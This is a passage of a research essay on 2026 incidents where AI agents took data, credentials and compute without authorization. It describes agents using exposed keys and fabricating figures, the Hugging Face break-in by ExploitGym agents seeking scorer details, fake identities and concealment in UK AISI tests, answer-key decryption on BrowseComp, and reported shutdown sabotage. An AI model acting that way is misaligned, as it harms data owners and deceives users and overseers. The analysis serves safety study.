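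OpenAI disclosed a similar case in which a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county searched public code repositories for exposed keys and used one without authorization. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the model still could not get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. OpenAI discovered this on May 25, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

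In this case the model used someone else's key, and it deceived the user rather than the owner of the data. It gained little by taking that risk, because it still had to choose between admitting failure and inventing an answer. The account comes from the company that ran the model, so it is better evidence about the task than an outsider's reading of web traffic, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

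### Non-public files in Australia and India

The best-known case of agents reaching non-public data is the Australian Medicare case of June 2026. OpenAI's agent reached both public and non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had got around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests. According to Cyprus Mail, he also said the evidence so far pointed to no broader compromise of the network.

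OpenAI said that its models had tried to look up answers on several Australian government websites and had taken actions the company did not intend, but it did not say what those actions were. Its own review found no sign of access to patient records.

Whether this was a hack is in dispute. Recorded Future News, a cybersecurity news outlet, examined archived copies of the portal and found that the site's code pointed the statistics service to an address that required no login. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agent may have simply followed the site's instructions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether the case would count as a hack in the normal sense.

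The case is an intrusion under the government's account, but the other account places it three steps lower on the scale, as access to non-public data without access controls. Both accounts could be partly right, because a website can block a request at one address and allow it at another. Neither the government nor OpenAI has released the agent's activity logs, which would show what the agent had tried before it reached the files.

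Repeated refusals give an agent at least some reason to think the owner does not want it there, even if the files were accessible. How strong that reason is depends on what the refusals meant. Many websites block automated visitors from pages that anyone may read, so an agent could take a refusal as a rule against automated access, or as a technical fault, without concluding that the files were confidential.

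The most sensitive data in the recorded cases belonged to businesses in India. On October 15, 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory called *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*. AI companies had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organizations during "research and evaluation activity on the internet" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*). The models had read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

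According to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), the agents used credentials and connection settings that the organizations had left exposed in software settings, public code and cloud services with overly broad permissions. The cases therefore mainly involve the use of other people's credentials, though some are closer to the taking of data left unprotected. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* adds that agents reused exposed credentials in different operations, and that the incidents did not necessarily involve defeating sophisticated security.

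These are the only cases here in which agents reportedly read personal data while working outside the limits of their tasks, but they are among the least documented. CERT-In did not name the companies, models or organizations, or disclose how many records the agents read. Its information came from the AI companies' voluntary reports. The phrase "research and evaluation" could describe an agent looking up a statistic or a test of hacking ability, which would have different implications for the argument about instrumental goals.

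The same advisory warns about criminals who use AI agents to break into Indian companies for money. Those agents did what their operators wanted. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* argues that these cases raise different questions of intent and accountability from cases in which an agent acts without instruction, although the victim suffers unauthorized access in both. Only the cases without instruction are evidence about whether agents adopt improper acquisition as a subgoal nobody assigned.

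In a November 3 article for the legal news service Law360, Carlson (2026) mentions further cases, in which agents accessed a research organization's non-public data and altered a third party's database. Altering a database goes beyond acquiring data, because the owner may no longer be able to trust its contents.

### Agents with instructions to break in

AI companies test their models' hacking ability by telling them to break into practice targets. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during such tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

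The same kind of misconfiguration affected Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model. Evoke Security's *Rogue Agents* reports that the model hacked an unnamed company through a weakness in another company's service. To measure what the models could do, both developers had removed the usual safeguards for the tests.

Such an intrusion is still improper, because a tester can authorize an attack on a practice machine but not on a stranger's company. But it is weaker evidence about instrumental goals than the research cases. An agent looking for the number of school counselors had to come up with hacking by itself, whereas an agent in a security test was assigned to hack and was wrong about which systems it was allowed to attack. If it had no way of telling that a target was real, the people who set up the test were mostly responsible for the error.

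Other security tests fall between these two kinds of case, because the agents were assigned to hack but went beyond what the assignment allowed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined 122 evaluations on two of its hacking challenges and, according to Evoke Security, found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned actions on the internet. The agents, which ran on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake online identities. Some of their actions targeted real people and organizations. If the agents used the fake identities to win somebody's trust, those identities are the clearest example in these records of the deception step on the scale.

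The Hugging Face incident also arose from tests of hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a question about medical spending. CovertSwarm, a security company, likewise warns that the Anthropic, Meta and UK cases are related but should not be grouped together. Google has reported similar incidents, according to The Indian Express.

### Processing power, storage and shared answers

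There is much less evidence of agents taking compute than of agents taking data. The clearest report concerns ROME, an agent developed by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a training system that runs the agent in isolated environments, lets it act over many steps, and uses the results to improve it. During training, ROME reportedly mined cryptocurrency, which involves performing large numbers of calculations in return for digital money, although nobody had asked it to.

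If ROME used machines that its developers had provided for training, it did not need to enter anyone else's system. The mining would then have breached the task's limits, because the agent had permission to use the processors only for its exercises. It would also have used the owner's electricity and slowed the training.

The ROME case is better evidence that agents can divert compute without instructions than that they do so because compute serves their goals. On Omohundro's account, an agent might mine currency because money is useful for almost any goal. But the currency would help ROME only if it could keep the money and spend it on something that improved its results, which seems doubtful for an agent in an isolated training environment.

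Some of the web-research agents used other people's computers on a much smaller scale. When they had the public scanning service open a page, they could also have its browser run a short program they had written. The Australian prescription figures, for example, were averaged on a computer that belonged to neither OpenAI nor the health institute. The agents probably wanted the access more than the processing power, since calculating a few averages takes almost no computation.

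The agents also used other people's websites to store and exchange messages. Investigators first found this on a German-language wiki, and later on many other sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, identified 18 previously undisclosed sites that agents had used between May and July. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that this was not hacking and was in some respects closer to spam. According to Nolan, agents made nearly 30 edits to one site, a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built.

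The storage was worth little, but the messages could save an agent a lot of work. On simple text-sharing sites, agents traded more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. On the German-language wiki, one agent asked for exact figures on Australian prescriptions and the settings it would need to look them up. An agent that reads another's answer does not have to search or calculate, so shared notes can partly substitute for both data and compute. Whether sharing is allowed depends on the task, but in an individual test, using another agent's answer is as improper as using an answer key.

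OpenAI found the same behavior inside its own systems, where models working on separate training exercises used an internal software repository as a message board while they looked for missing input files. They never recovered the files. In another case, agents told to use only local files shared files through a public hosting site, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports.

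In another case from the same disclosure, a user asked a model for the names of lakes above a certain size and wanted a source that could be opened in a browser. The model had already worked out the correct answer with a program, but it uploaded a file to the internet without asking so that it could cite the file. An agent whose instructions or scorer requires proof may therefore have a reason to manufacture evidence as well as to acquire it.

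### Gaps in the record

None of these cases shows how often agents take data or compute without authorization. OpenAI said its reports describe individual instances and should not be taken as a measure of how often its models behave this way. By early October, the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents and was searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It still considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe it had found.

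Calculating a rate from a count of organizations requires the number of tasks that the agents carried out. For example, 100 incidents would be a rate of 1 percent if the agents carried out 10,000 tasks, but one in a million if they carried out 100 million. Counts of requests have the same limitation, because a single question may produce 200,000 requests and a single agent may send 13 hostile ones. The UK institute reported 19 instances in 122 evaluations, but those evaluations covered only two hacking challenges, so the rate cannot be applied to ordinary research.

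The outside investigators also saw an unusual selection of cases, and the failed attempts in the public record may not represent what happened elsewhere. Outsiders could study the requests mainly because the scanning service and the Portuguese archive made them public by default. On June 14, agents created a disposable email address and tried to register with the scanning service, whose account holders can keep their scans private. Cable and colleagues therefore cannot rule out successful attacks through private scans or by other means.

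Majid and colleagues found that some records had disappeared or become inaccessible, and public evidence alone did not let them rule out access to sensitive data. A company's own transcripts may also be incomplete. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face investigation had used a trick that altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined.

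NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that none of the Indian organizations detected the access themselves. Australia's investigation will examine why government systems missed the Medicare case. Owners can easily miss a theft when an agent copies files and leaves the originals in place, so the lack of a report from an organization is weak evidence that no agent took its data.

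Investigators connected activity on different sites by matching usernames, messages and identical strings of data, and by tracing some internet addresses to cloud servers that OpenAI sometimes uses. With these methods, they can also mistake a person or another company's agent for one of OpenAI's. Given this risk, Transluce reasonably declined to attribute the Canadian attempts with confidence.

Motive is even harder to infer from web traffic. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric Security, said the agents might have been covering their tracks on purpose, but Yeni Şafak reports that the company could not tell whether the missing records reflected concealment or the constraints of a test. The requests would look the same whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule or mistook every refusal for a technical fault and tried something else.

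## Why the agents did it: transcripts, experiments and rival explanations

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could examine both web traffic and the reasoning that many of the agents wrote as they worked. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic have also published figures on agents that overstepped during tests. This evidence bears on three explanations for the agents' behavior.

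One explanation is means-end reasoning, in which the agent sought data or access because it judged that this would help with its task. If so, its interest in data should depend on how useful it believes the data to be. It should use a permitted route when one works as well, and ignore files that can't affect its result.

Another explanation is habit. Training that rewards results strengthens whatever behavior led to them, so an agent that often earned reward by getting around obstacles may come to do it without deliberating. If so, the behavior should become more common as training proceeds, differ between models given the same task, and appear even when it doesn't help the agent.

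The remaining explanation is that the people who set the task were at fault. An impossible task gives the agent a motive to cheat, because it can't pass honestly. Unclear limits don't create a motive, but the agent may overstep them because it thinks it has permission. If either mistake is the cause, overstepping should be concentrated in faulty tasks and mostly disappear once somebody fixes them.

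All three explanations can be true together. Training could produce an agent that reasons well about means and has little aversion to forbidden ones (a low W in the earlier incentive model), and a faulty task could then give it an opportunity to use them. But an agent can't both misunderstand a limit and knowingly break it, and the more closely its behavior follows how useful the data is, the less blind habit can explain it.

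### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Its investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

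OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that for 30 to 40 percent of the practice programs, the specified weakness doesn't let anyone in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

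Part of that difference may be due to how long the agents worked. According to OpenAI, agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board, and an agent with a hopeless task has reason to keep working. But a ratio of 47 is hard to explain unless the tasks also mattered a lot.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need Hugging Face for the answers. They didn't submit the flags because they expected to be disqualified. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a model would read their transcripts and see that they had not used the specified weakness. As METR understands it, OpenAI never implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

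They were therefore pursuing information that had little real use but seemed valuable to them. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and that an agent is 95 percent sure the check exists. Submitting the flag at once then has an expected value of 0.05. If learning how the scorer works would give the agent a one in five chance of getting past the check, the expected value rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the information seems to be worth 0.19. Because there was no check, it was actually worth nothing. A mistaken belief can thus give an agent a strong reason to break into a company that has nothing it needs.

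The agents hoped to find records of other attempts at ExploitGym on Hugging Face that might reveal how the scorer worked. METR judged this a more important motive than stealing solutions. Its investigators used AI tools to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason the agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
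|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tools also assigned each agent a main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

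OpenAI instead emphasizes that the agents thought Hugging Face might host solutions and tried to cheat by finding them. METR considers the two motives hard to tell apart in many transcripts, which narrows the disagreement, but the difference still matters for understanding what the agents were pursuing. An agent that only wanted to find a real way into the practice program would have had no use for the scorer's rule, so the interest that 97 of 100 agents showed in the scorer suggests they wanted to pass.

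Some agents also avoided information. This is good evidence that they were weighing its usefulness, because an agent that collected data out of habit would not have avoided it. These agents believed that the scorer would look for the first place where the flag appeared in an agent's transcript. They called an agent that had seen its flag too early "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because looking would leave a trace that the scorer might read.

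In one of the few transcripts that come close to an expected-utility calculation, another agent had prepared an experiment that would send the others information about the scorer when it submitted its work. Shortly before submitting, the agent estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 percent of cases and had perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of spoiling the agent's own result, then removed it.

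METR found that many other agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something interesting. The agent that became one of the main coordinators noted that a search of one set of records had found nothing, but thought that other logs might contain something new. Two-thirds of the agents in the table wanted infrastructure or credentials in general, as the argument for convergent instrumental goals would predict, but a habit of taking whatever access is available would produce the same result.

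Means-end reasoning about an agent's own task also doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run this way. After others urged it on, it reasoned that its own utility was perhaps already near zero and that the sacrifice was rational. That reasoning shows why it would have little to lose, but doesn't explain why it wanted to help the others.

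METR noticed no agents that took the others' discoveries and contributed nothing, though a group of selfish maximizers should have included some. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents when they have a tool for it, and it believes this training carried over to the message board. The agents' sharing is the best evidence in this incident that they acted from trained habit. But OpenAI's training may not be the whole explanation, because METR notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too.

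### Knowing that the attack was out of scope

Under the ExploitGym instructions, each agent was to use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used any other approach. METR used AI tools to check samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood they were doing something unintended. The tools often found such signs, and METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope and gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it."

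Unclear scope is therefore a poor explanation of this attack, at least for the agents in those samples. Impossible tasks remain a good explanation. The remark about peers also suggests a cause that none of the three explanations quite covers, which is that an agent, like a person, may take a rule less seriously when it sees hundreds of other agents ignoring it.

METR documents one outright refusal, by an agent that noticed what another agent seemed to be doing with a Hugging Face account, called it malicious, and decided to stay away. Others showed partial restraint. One agent had a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and it held back on ethical grounds but kept using other credentials it had no right to. Another asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request a private dataset. An agent that read the request vetoed it as social engineering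 (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied. In that exchange at least, the agents treated contacting a real person as more serious than breaking into computers.

Roughly 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack. Some of them had stopped running before it began, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent took part. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Their reasons for not doing so included that reporting wasn't their task and that they had no way to do it.

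METR's findings have important limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which ran from June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded how training had produced the behavior and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, so the investigators could say little about the habit explanation. They had records of slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, but they could not run new tests on the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved.

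The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the figures in the table carefully.

Even perfect classification would show only what reasons the agents gave, and an agent that acts out of habit can still write down a plausible purpose. The 700 agents also read the same messages on one message board and copied one another, so for testing an explanation they are closer to a single observation than to 700.

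### What training rewarded

OpenAI looked into the training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent gained more control over its machine than its trainers had intended, used that control to change the time, and also received the reward.

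This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model. The rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

The habit explanation predicts such increases. They would also occur if the model had simply become more capable, since an agent that reasons better about how to reach its goal will find ways that a weaker one misses. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would need to train a second copy of the model on the same exercises without rewarding the unintended solutions, and see whether the increases still occurred.

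The exercise with the post was faulty because the permitted interface offered no way to complete it. If an agent is given an impossible exercise in training and earns reward by overstepping its permissions, it learns that overstepping works and may later do the same on tasks that are not faulty. OpenAI says it tries to fix such exercises but finds it difficult to catch every fault at the scale of its training runs.

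The behavior seems to respond to instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing OpenAI's brief research prompts with the instructions and software from its products could cut the rate to less than 1 percent of its previous level. The product instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds.

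This is a large effect, but the experiments changed the instructions and the software together, so clearer limits may explain only part of it. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough when agents can communicate. If 1,000 agents would otherwise have overstepped, 10 still would, and at Hugging Face only one agent had to find working credentials and post them for the others.

### Misconfigured tests in the UK

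AISI's *Incident Report* is the best source on agents that overstepped while working on faulty tasks outside OpenAI. Its testers ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, giving the agent a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. They deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In 10 runs, the agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, 19 in total.

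| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. The models faced the same challenges, so the difference suggests that training matters, but it could also reflect ability or an uneven spread of faulty prompts. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by Mythos 5.

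AISI says the agents acted as they did to complete the task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope, which put it in much the same position as the OpenAI agents given impossible tasks. But in other runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The behavior therefore doesn't require a task that is, or seems, impossible.

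It is harder to judge how clear the limits were. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering or the open internet, because it had not been obvious that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, likewise says that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. But according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said that its model's two actions used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited. Both accounts could be right if the prompt specified the permitted uses of the internet without listing every prohibited one.

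In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent used its fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent that hides its actions presumably knows that somebody would object to them, but it might also hide them if it believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation, since concealment is a normal part of a simulated attack. AISI's analysis of what the agent believed has had mixed results so far.

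### An answer key on the open web

Unlike the agents at OpenAI and AISI, which were told to hack something but chose the wrong target, Claude Opus 4.6 had no instructions to hack anything when Anthropic tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In a post quoted in *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes two cases in which the model guessed that it was taking a test, identified which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder reports that the model went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions.

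*Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that Anthropic made the decryption sound far more impressive than it was. The means of decrypting the answers was public, so the model didn't break any encryption. This is a fair criticism of claims about the model's skill, but it hardly affects the question of motive, because the agent still went looking for a file that someone had encrypted to keep the answers from test-takers.

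According to flyingpenguin's summary of the post, the model first used more than 30 million tokens (words or word fragments) on legitimate research. Like the web-research agents that tried ordinary means first, it may have been weighing its options or following a habit of trying something else when stuck.

Unclear scope explains this case better than the one at Hugging Face. An instruction only to find an answer on the web doesn't rule out any particular page. But the agent had worked out that it was taking a test, so it should also have known that test-takers aren't meant to use the answer key.

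Such cases were rare. When several agents worked together on each question, Anthropic flagged unintended solutions on 11 of 1,266 questions, or 0.87 percent. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a set of notes on the case, reports that nine of these involved answers that had leaked onto public pages and only two involved a deliberate search for the key. The rate for agents working alone was 0.24 percent, and the notes attribute the difference to groups doing more searching.

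When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the agents still answered eight correctly, so they could solve most of the questions honestly. The figures don't show whether that was true of the two questions where the agent sought the key.

### Collections of cases and comparisons between models

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR has kept adding cases since it began the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 25 of the cases, the agent both went beyond its scope and took steps to deceive someone about it, which is difficult to explain as an innocent misunderstanding.

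Misunderstandings could still account for a large share of all cases of overstepping, because the catalogue includes only cases where the agent clearly acted against the user's wishes, which excludes agents that misread an ambiguous instruction. The catalogue also does not give a rate.

Comparing many models could in principle reveal the effect of training. InstrumentalEval, a set of tests that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, was an early attempt. The researchers expected models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, to pursue instrumental goals more readily than models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. In their first experiments, a model told to make money started copying itself, which fits means-end reasoning because copies might earn money too. But comparing the two groups is a weak test of the effect of training, because the models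 also differ in ability and in much else.

The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every frontier model AISI tested for cheating did cheat, so whatever causes the cheating is not unique to one company. But companies train and test their models in similar ways, so the finding fits all three explanations.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

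In the Hugging Face attack, impossible tasks best explain which agents started looking for a way to cheat. Means-end reasoning explains well why they pursued the scorer, and training explains why they cooperated and perhaps why they were willing to break in at all. A misunderstanding of the rules explains little about this attack, but it may explain more about the agents that searched the web for statistics, whose reasoning is mostly not public.

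A firmer answer requires changing one thing at a time. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did this to test whether unclear instructions could explain why some models resisted shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, had found that some models working through math problems sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut down their computer, and many people saw this as self-preservation. The two researchers kept the setup and added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models they tested then stopped resisting, which suggests that they had been trying to finish their work under instructions that left the priority unclear.

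Clear instructions may not have this effect on every model. Palisade later reported that some models still sometimes interfered after being explicitly told not to. The method matters more here than the result, because an experimenter could use it to study how agents access data. Some agents would get only a general instruction to find a figure, while others would also be told that they must use published sources and that a missing answer is better than an unauthorized one.

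That would test only the clarity of the limits. A full experiment would vary whether the task has an honest solution, whether the instructions state the limits, and what the agent is rewarded for in training. The first two can be varied without changing the model. To vary the third, the experimenters would train two copies of one model on the same exercises, rewarding one copy for any correct result and the other only for those reached by permitted means. With two versions of each factor, there would be eight combinations to compare.

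The experimenters could help separate means-end reasoning from habit by adding a condition in which the agent will find an off-limits file whose contents obviously can't affect the result. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

| Change, with everything else the same | Means-end reasoning | Trained habit | Faulty task or unclear limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an impossible task an honest solution | Less overstepping, if the honest route is about as good | Little change | Much less, if impossibility was the fault |
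| State the limits explicitly | Little change, unless the agent cares about the limits | Little change | Much less, if the agent had misunderstood |
| In training, reward only permitted solutions | Less, if this changes what the agent counts as success | Much less | Little change |
| Make the off-limits data useless | Almost none | Little change | Little change, if the agent thinks it has permission |

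Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose agents overstepped in 40 percent of impossible tasks with unclear limits and in 2 percent of every other combination. Neither fault alone would raise the rate, so a company could prevent most of the overstepping by fixing whichever was easier. If the copy rewarded for any result still overstepped in 20 percent of solvable tasks with clear limits, better task design would not be enough to prevent it.

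The experiment would need many runs. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts produce zero cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Even the 280 attempts without cheating that Ozer and Nti recorded are therefore compatible with a rate of roughly 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts for each combination. The agents would also have to be unable to communicate, since otherwise one agent's discovery could change how the others behave.

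An agent might also realize that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp. It may then leave the off-limits file alone because it thinks the file is bait, or take more than it would from an actual company because it thinks nothing in the test is real. The experimenters could reduce the problem by copying ordinary work as closely as possible, including its accidental faults, and by checking whether agents that mention a test behave differently from those that don't.

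## Goals and training that would remove the motive

Some of the agents that took data improperly in 2026 might not have done so if people had given them better tasks. But a company can't foresee every task its users will set, and an agent that cares only about its result may take data even when the task is sound. Many proposals therefore aim to change the agent's goals so that it would gain little from stealing a file, even if nobody noticed.

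### Adding terms to the goal

Omohundro expected instrumental goals to have a quite negative overall effect unless designers countered them with "prosocial terms" in the agent's utility function. He compared a chess robot without such terms to a human sociopath fixated on chess. Designers could, for example, set the robot's utility at the number of games it wins minus 50 for every computer it breaks into. Breaking into a rival's computer for private notes that would win it two extra games would then lower the robot's utility, but it would still have a reason to buy chess books.

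A penalty term covers only the wrongs its designers thought of. Turner imagines a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize kicking credit cards. A robot with a penalty for break-ins could likewise read an unpublished file on an unprotected server. Designers listing forbidden acts before 2026 would probably not have included using a high school teacher's chemistry wiki as a message board.

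Developers could instead penalize all improper acquisition at once, but the training program would need a way to recognize it. That was close to hopeless with a handwritten utility function. It is less hopeless now because a language model can read a record of an agent's actions and judge whether the data's owner would have objected. But the agent may then learn to avoid only what the judging model notices. Turner warns more generally that an intelligent agent may know what people wanted and still not do it.

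### Uncertainty about what people want

Another approach is to leave the goal open and have the agent find out what people want. In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share one utility function, but only the person knows it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

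*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

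The gain of 8 is the harm that the question prevents: a 40 percent chance that Alice doesn't want the hotel, times an average loss of 20. In general, if U is a plan's unknown value to the person and the plan looks good on average, asking gains

P(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0).

The expected benefit of asking the person is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan might be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, where the information is the person's answer. They assume that the person always answers rationally.

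The same calculation applies to an agent that has found an exposed access key and is unsure whether its user would want the key used. But if the agent's goal covers only the user's wishes, it will ask the wrong person, since a user can't authorize access to someone else's database. The utility function it is trying to learn would have to include the interests of the insurer and its patients, and the agent will never be able to ask most of them.

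The gain from asking also shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so any inconvenience greater than 0.5 would stop it from asking. An agent can also become confident through experience. Suppose it starts with no idea how often its user will object to a download, and the user approves 50 in a row. By a standard estimate, the chance of an objection to the next one is 1 in 52. If an unwanted download does 20 units of harm, asking prevents an expected loss of only about 0.4, even though the next file might contain medical records.

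Mistaken answers weaken the incentive further. Alice may, for example, misspeak or deceive herself about what she wants. Neth calculates that the more confident assistant should book without asking if her answers are misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time. For the less confident assistant, the threshold is about 31 percent. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible.

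### Learning about people without asking them

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to gather information about them, which can lead it to snoop as well as to ask. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes robots that learn people's preferences by watching their imperfect demonstrations. The hotel assistant might learn as much from Alice's private messages as from her answer. If being asked annoys her enough to lower the value by 1, asking is worth 17 and reading the messages is worth 18.

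A defender of assistance games can reply that Alice also has wishes about her privacy, so an agent that is unsure about them should ask before it reads her messages. This reply works only if the designers made privacy one of the things she might care about, because otherwise the agent won't be unsure about her privacy wishes and won't have this reason to ask.

Watching a user also doesn't always reveal what they want. A user who wants only public sources would open a published report, but so might one who is equally happy with an unpublished file or a colleague's login. If the agent starts with even odds between the two, and the second kind of user picks among the three sources at random, seeing a user open the report raises the probability of the first kind to only 75 percent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that watching can raise this probability only up to a limit when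 every action that is best for one goal is also best for another.

A well-chosen question can resolve uncertainty that remains after watching a person. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), robots asked about the parts of a task that a person's teaching had left unclear. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, this improved on a standard method by up to 30.8 percent. Researchers have also applied assistance games to much larger problems. Earlier work considered around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) used an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

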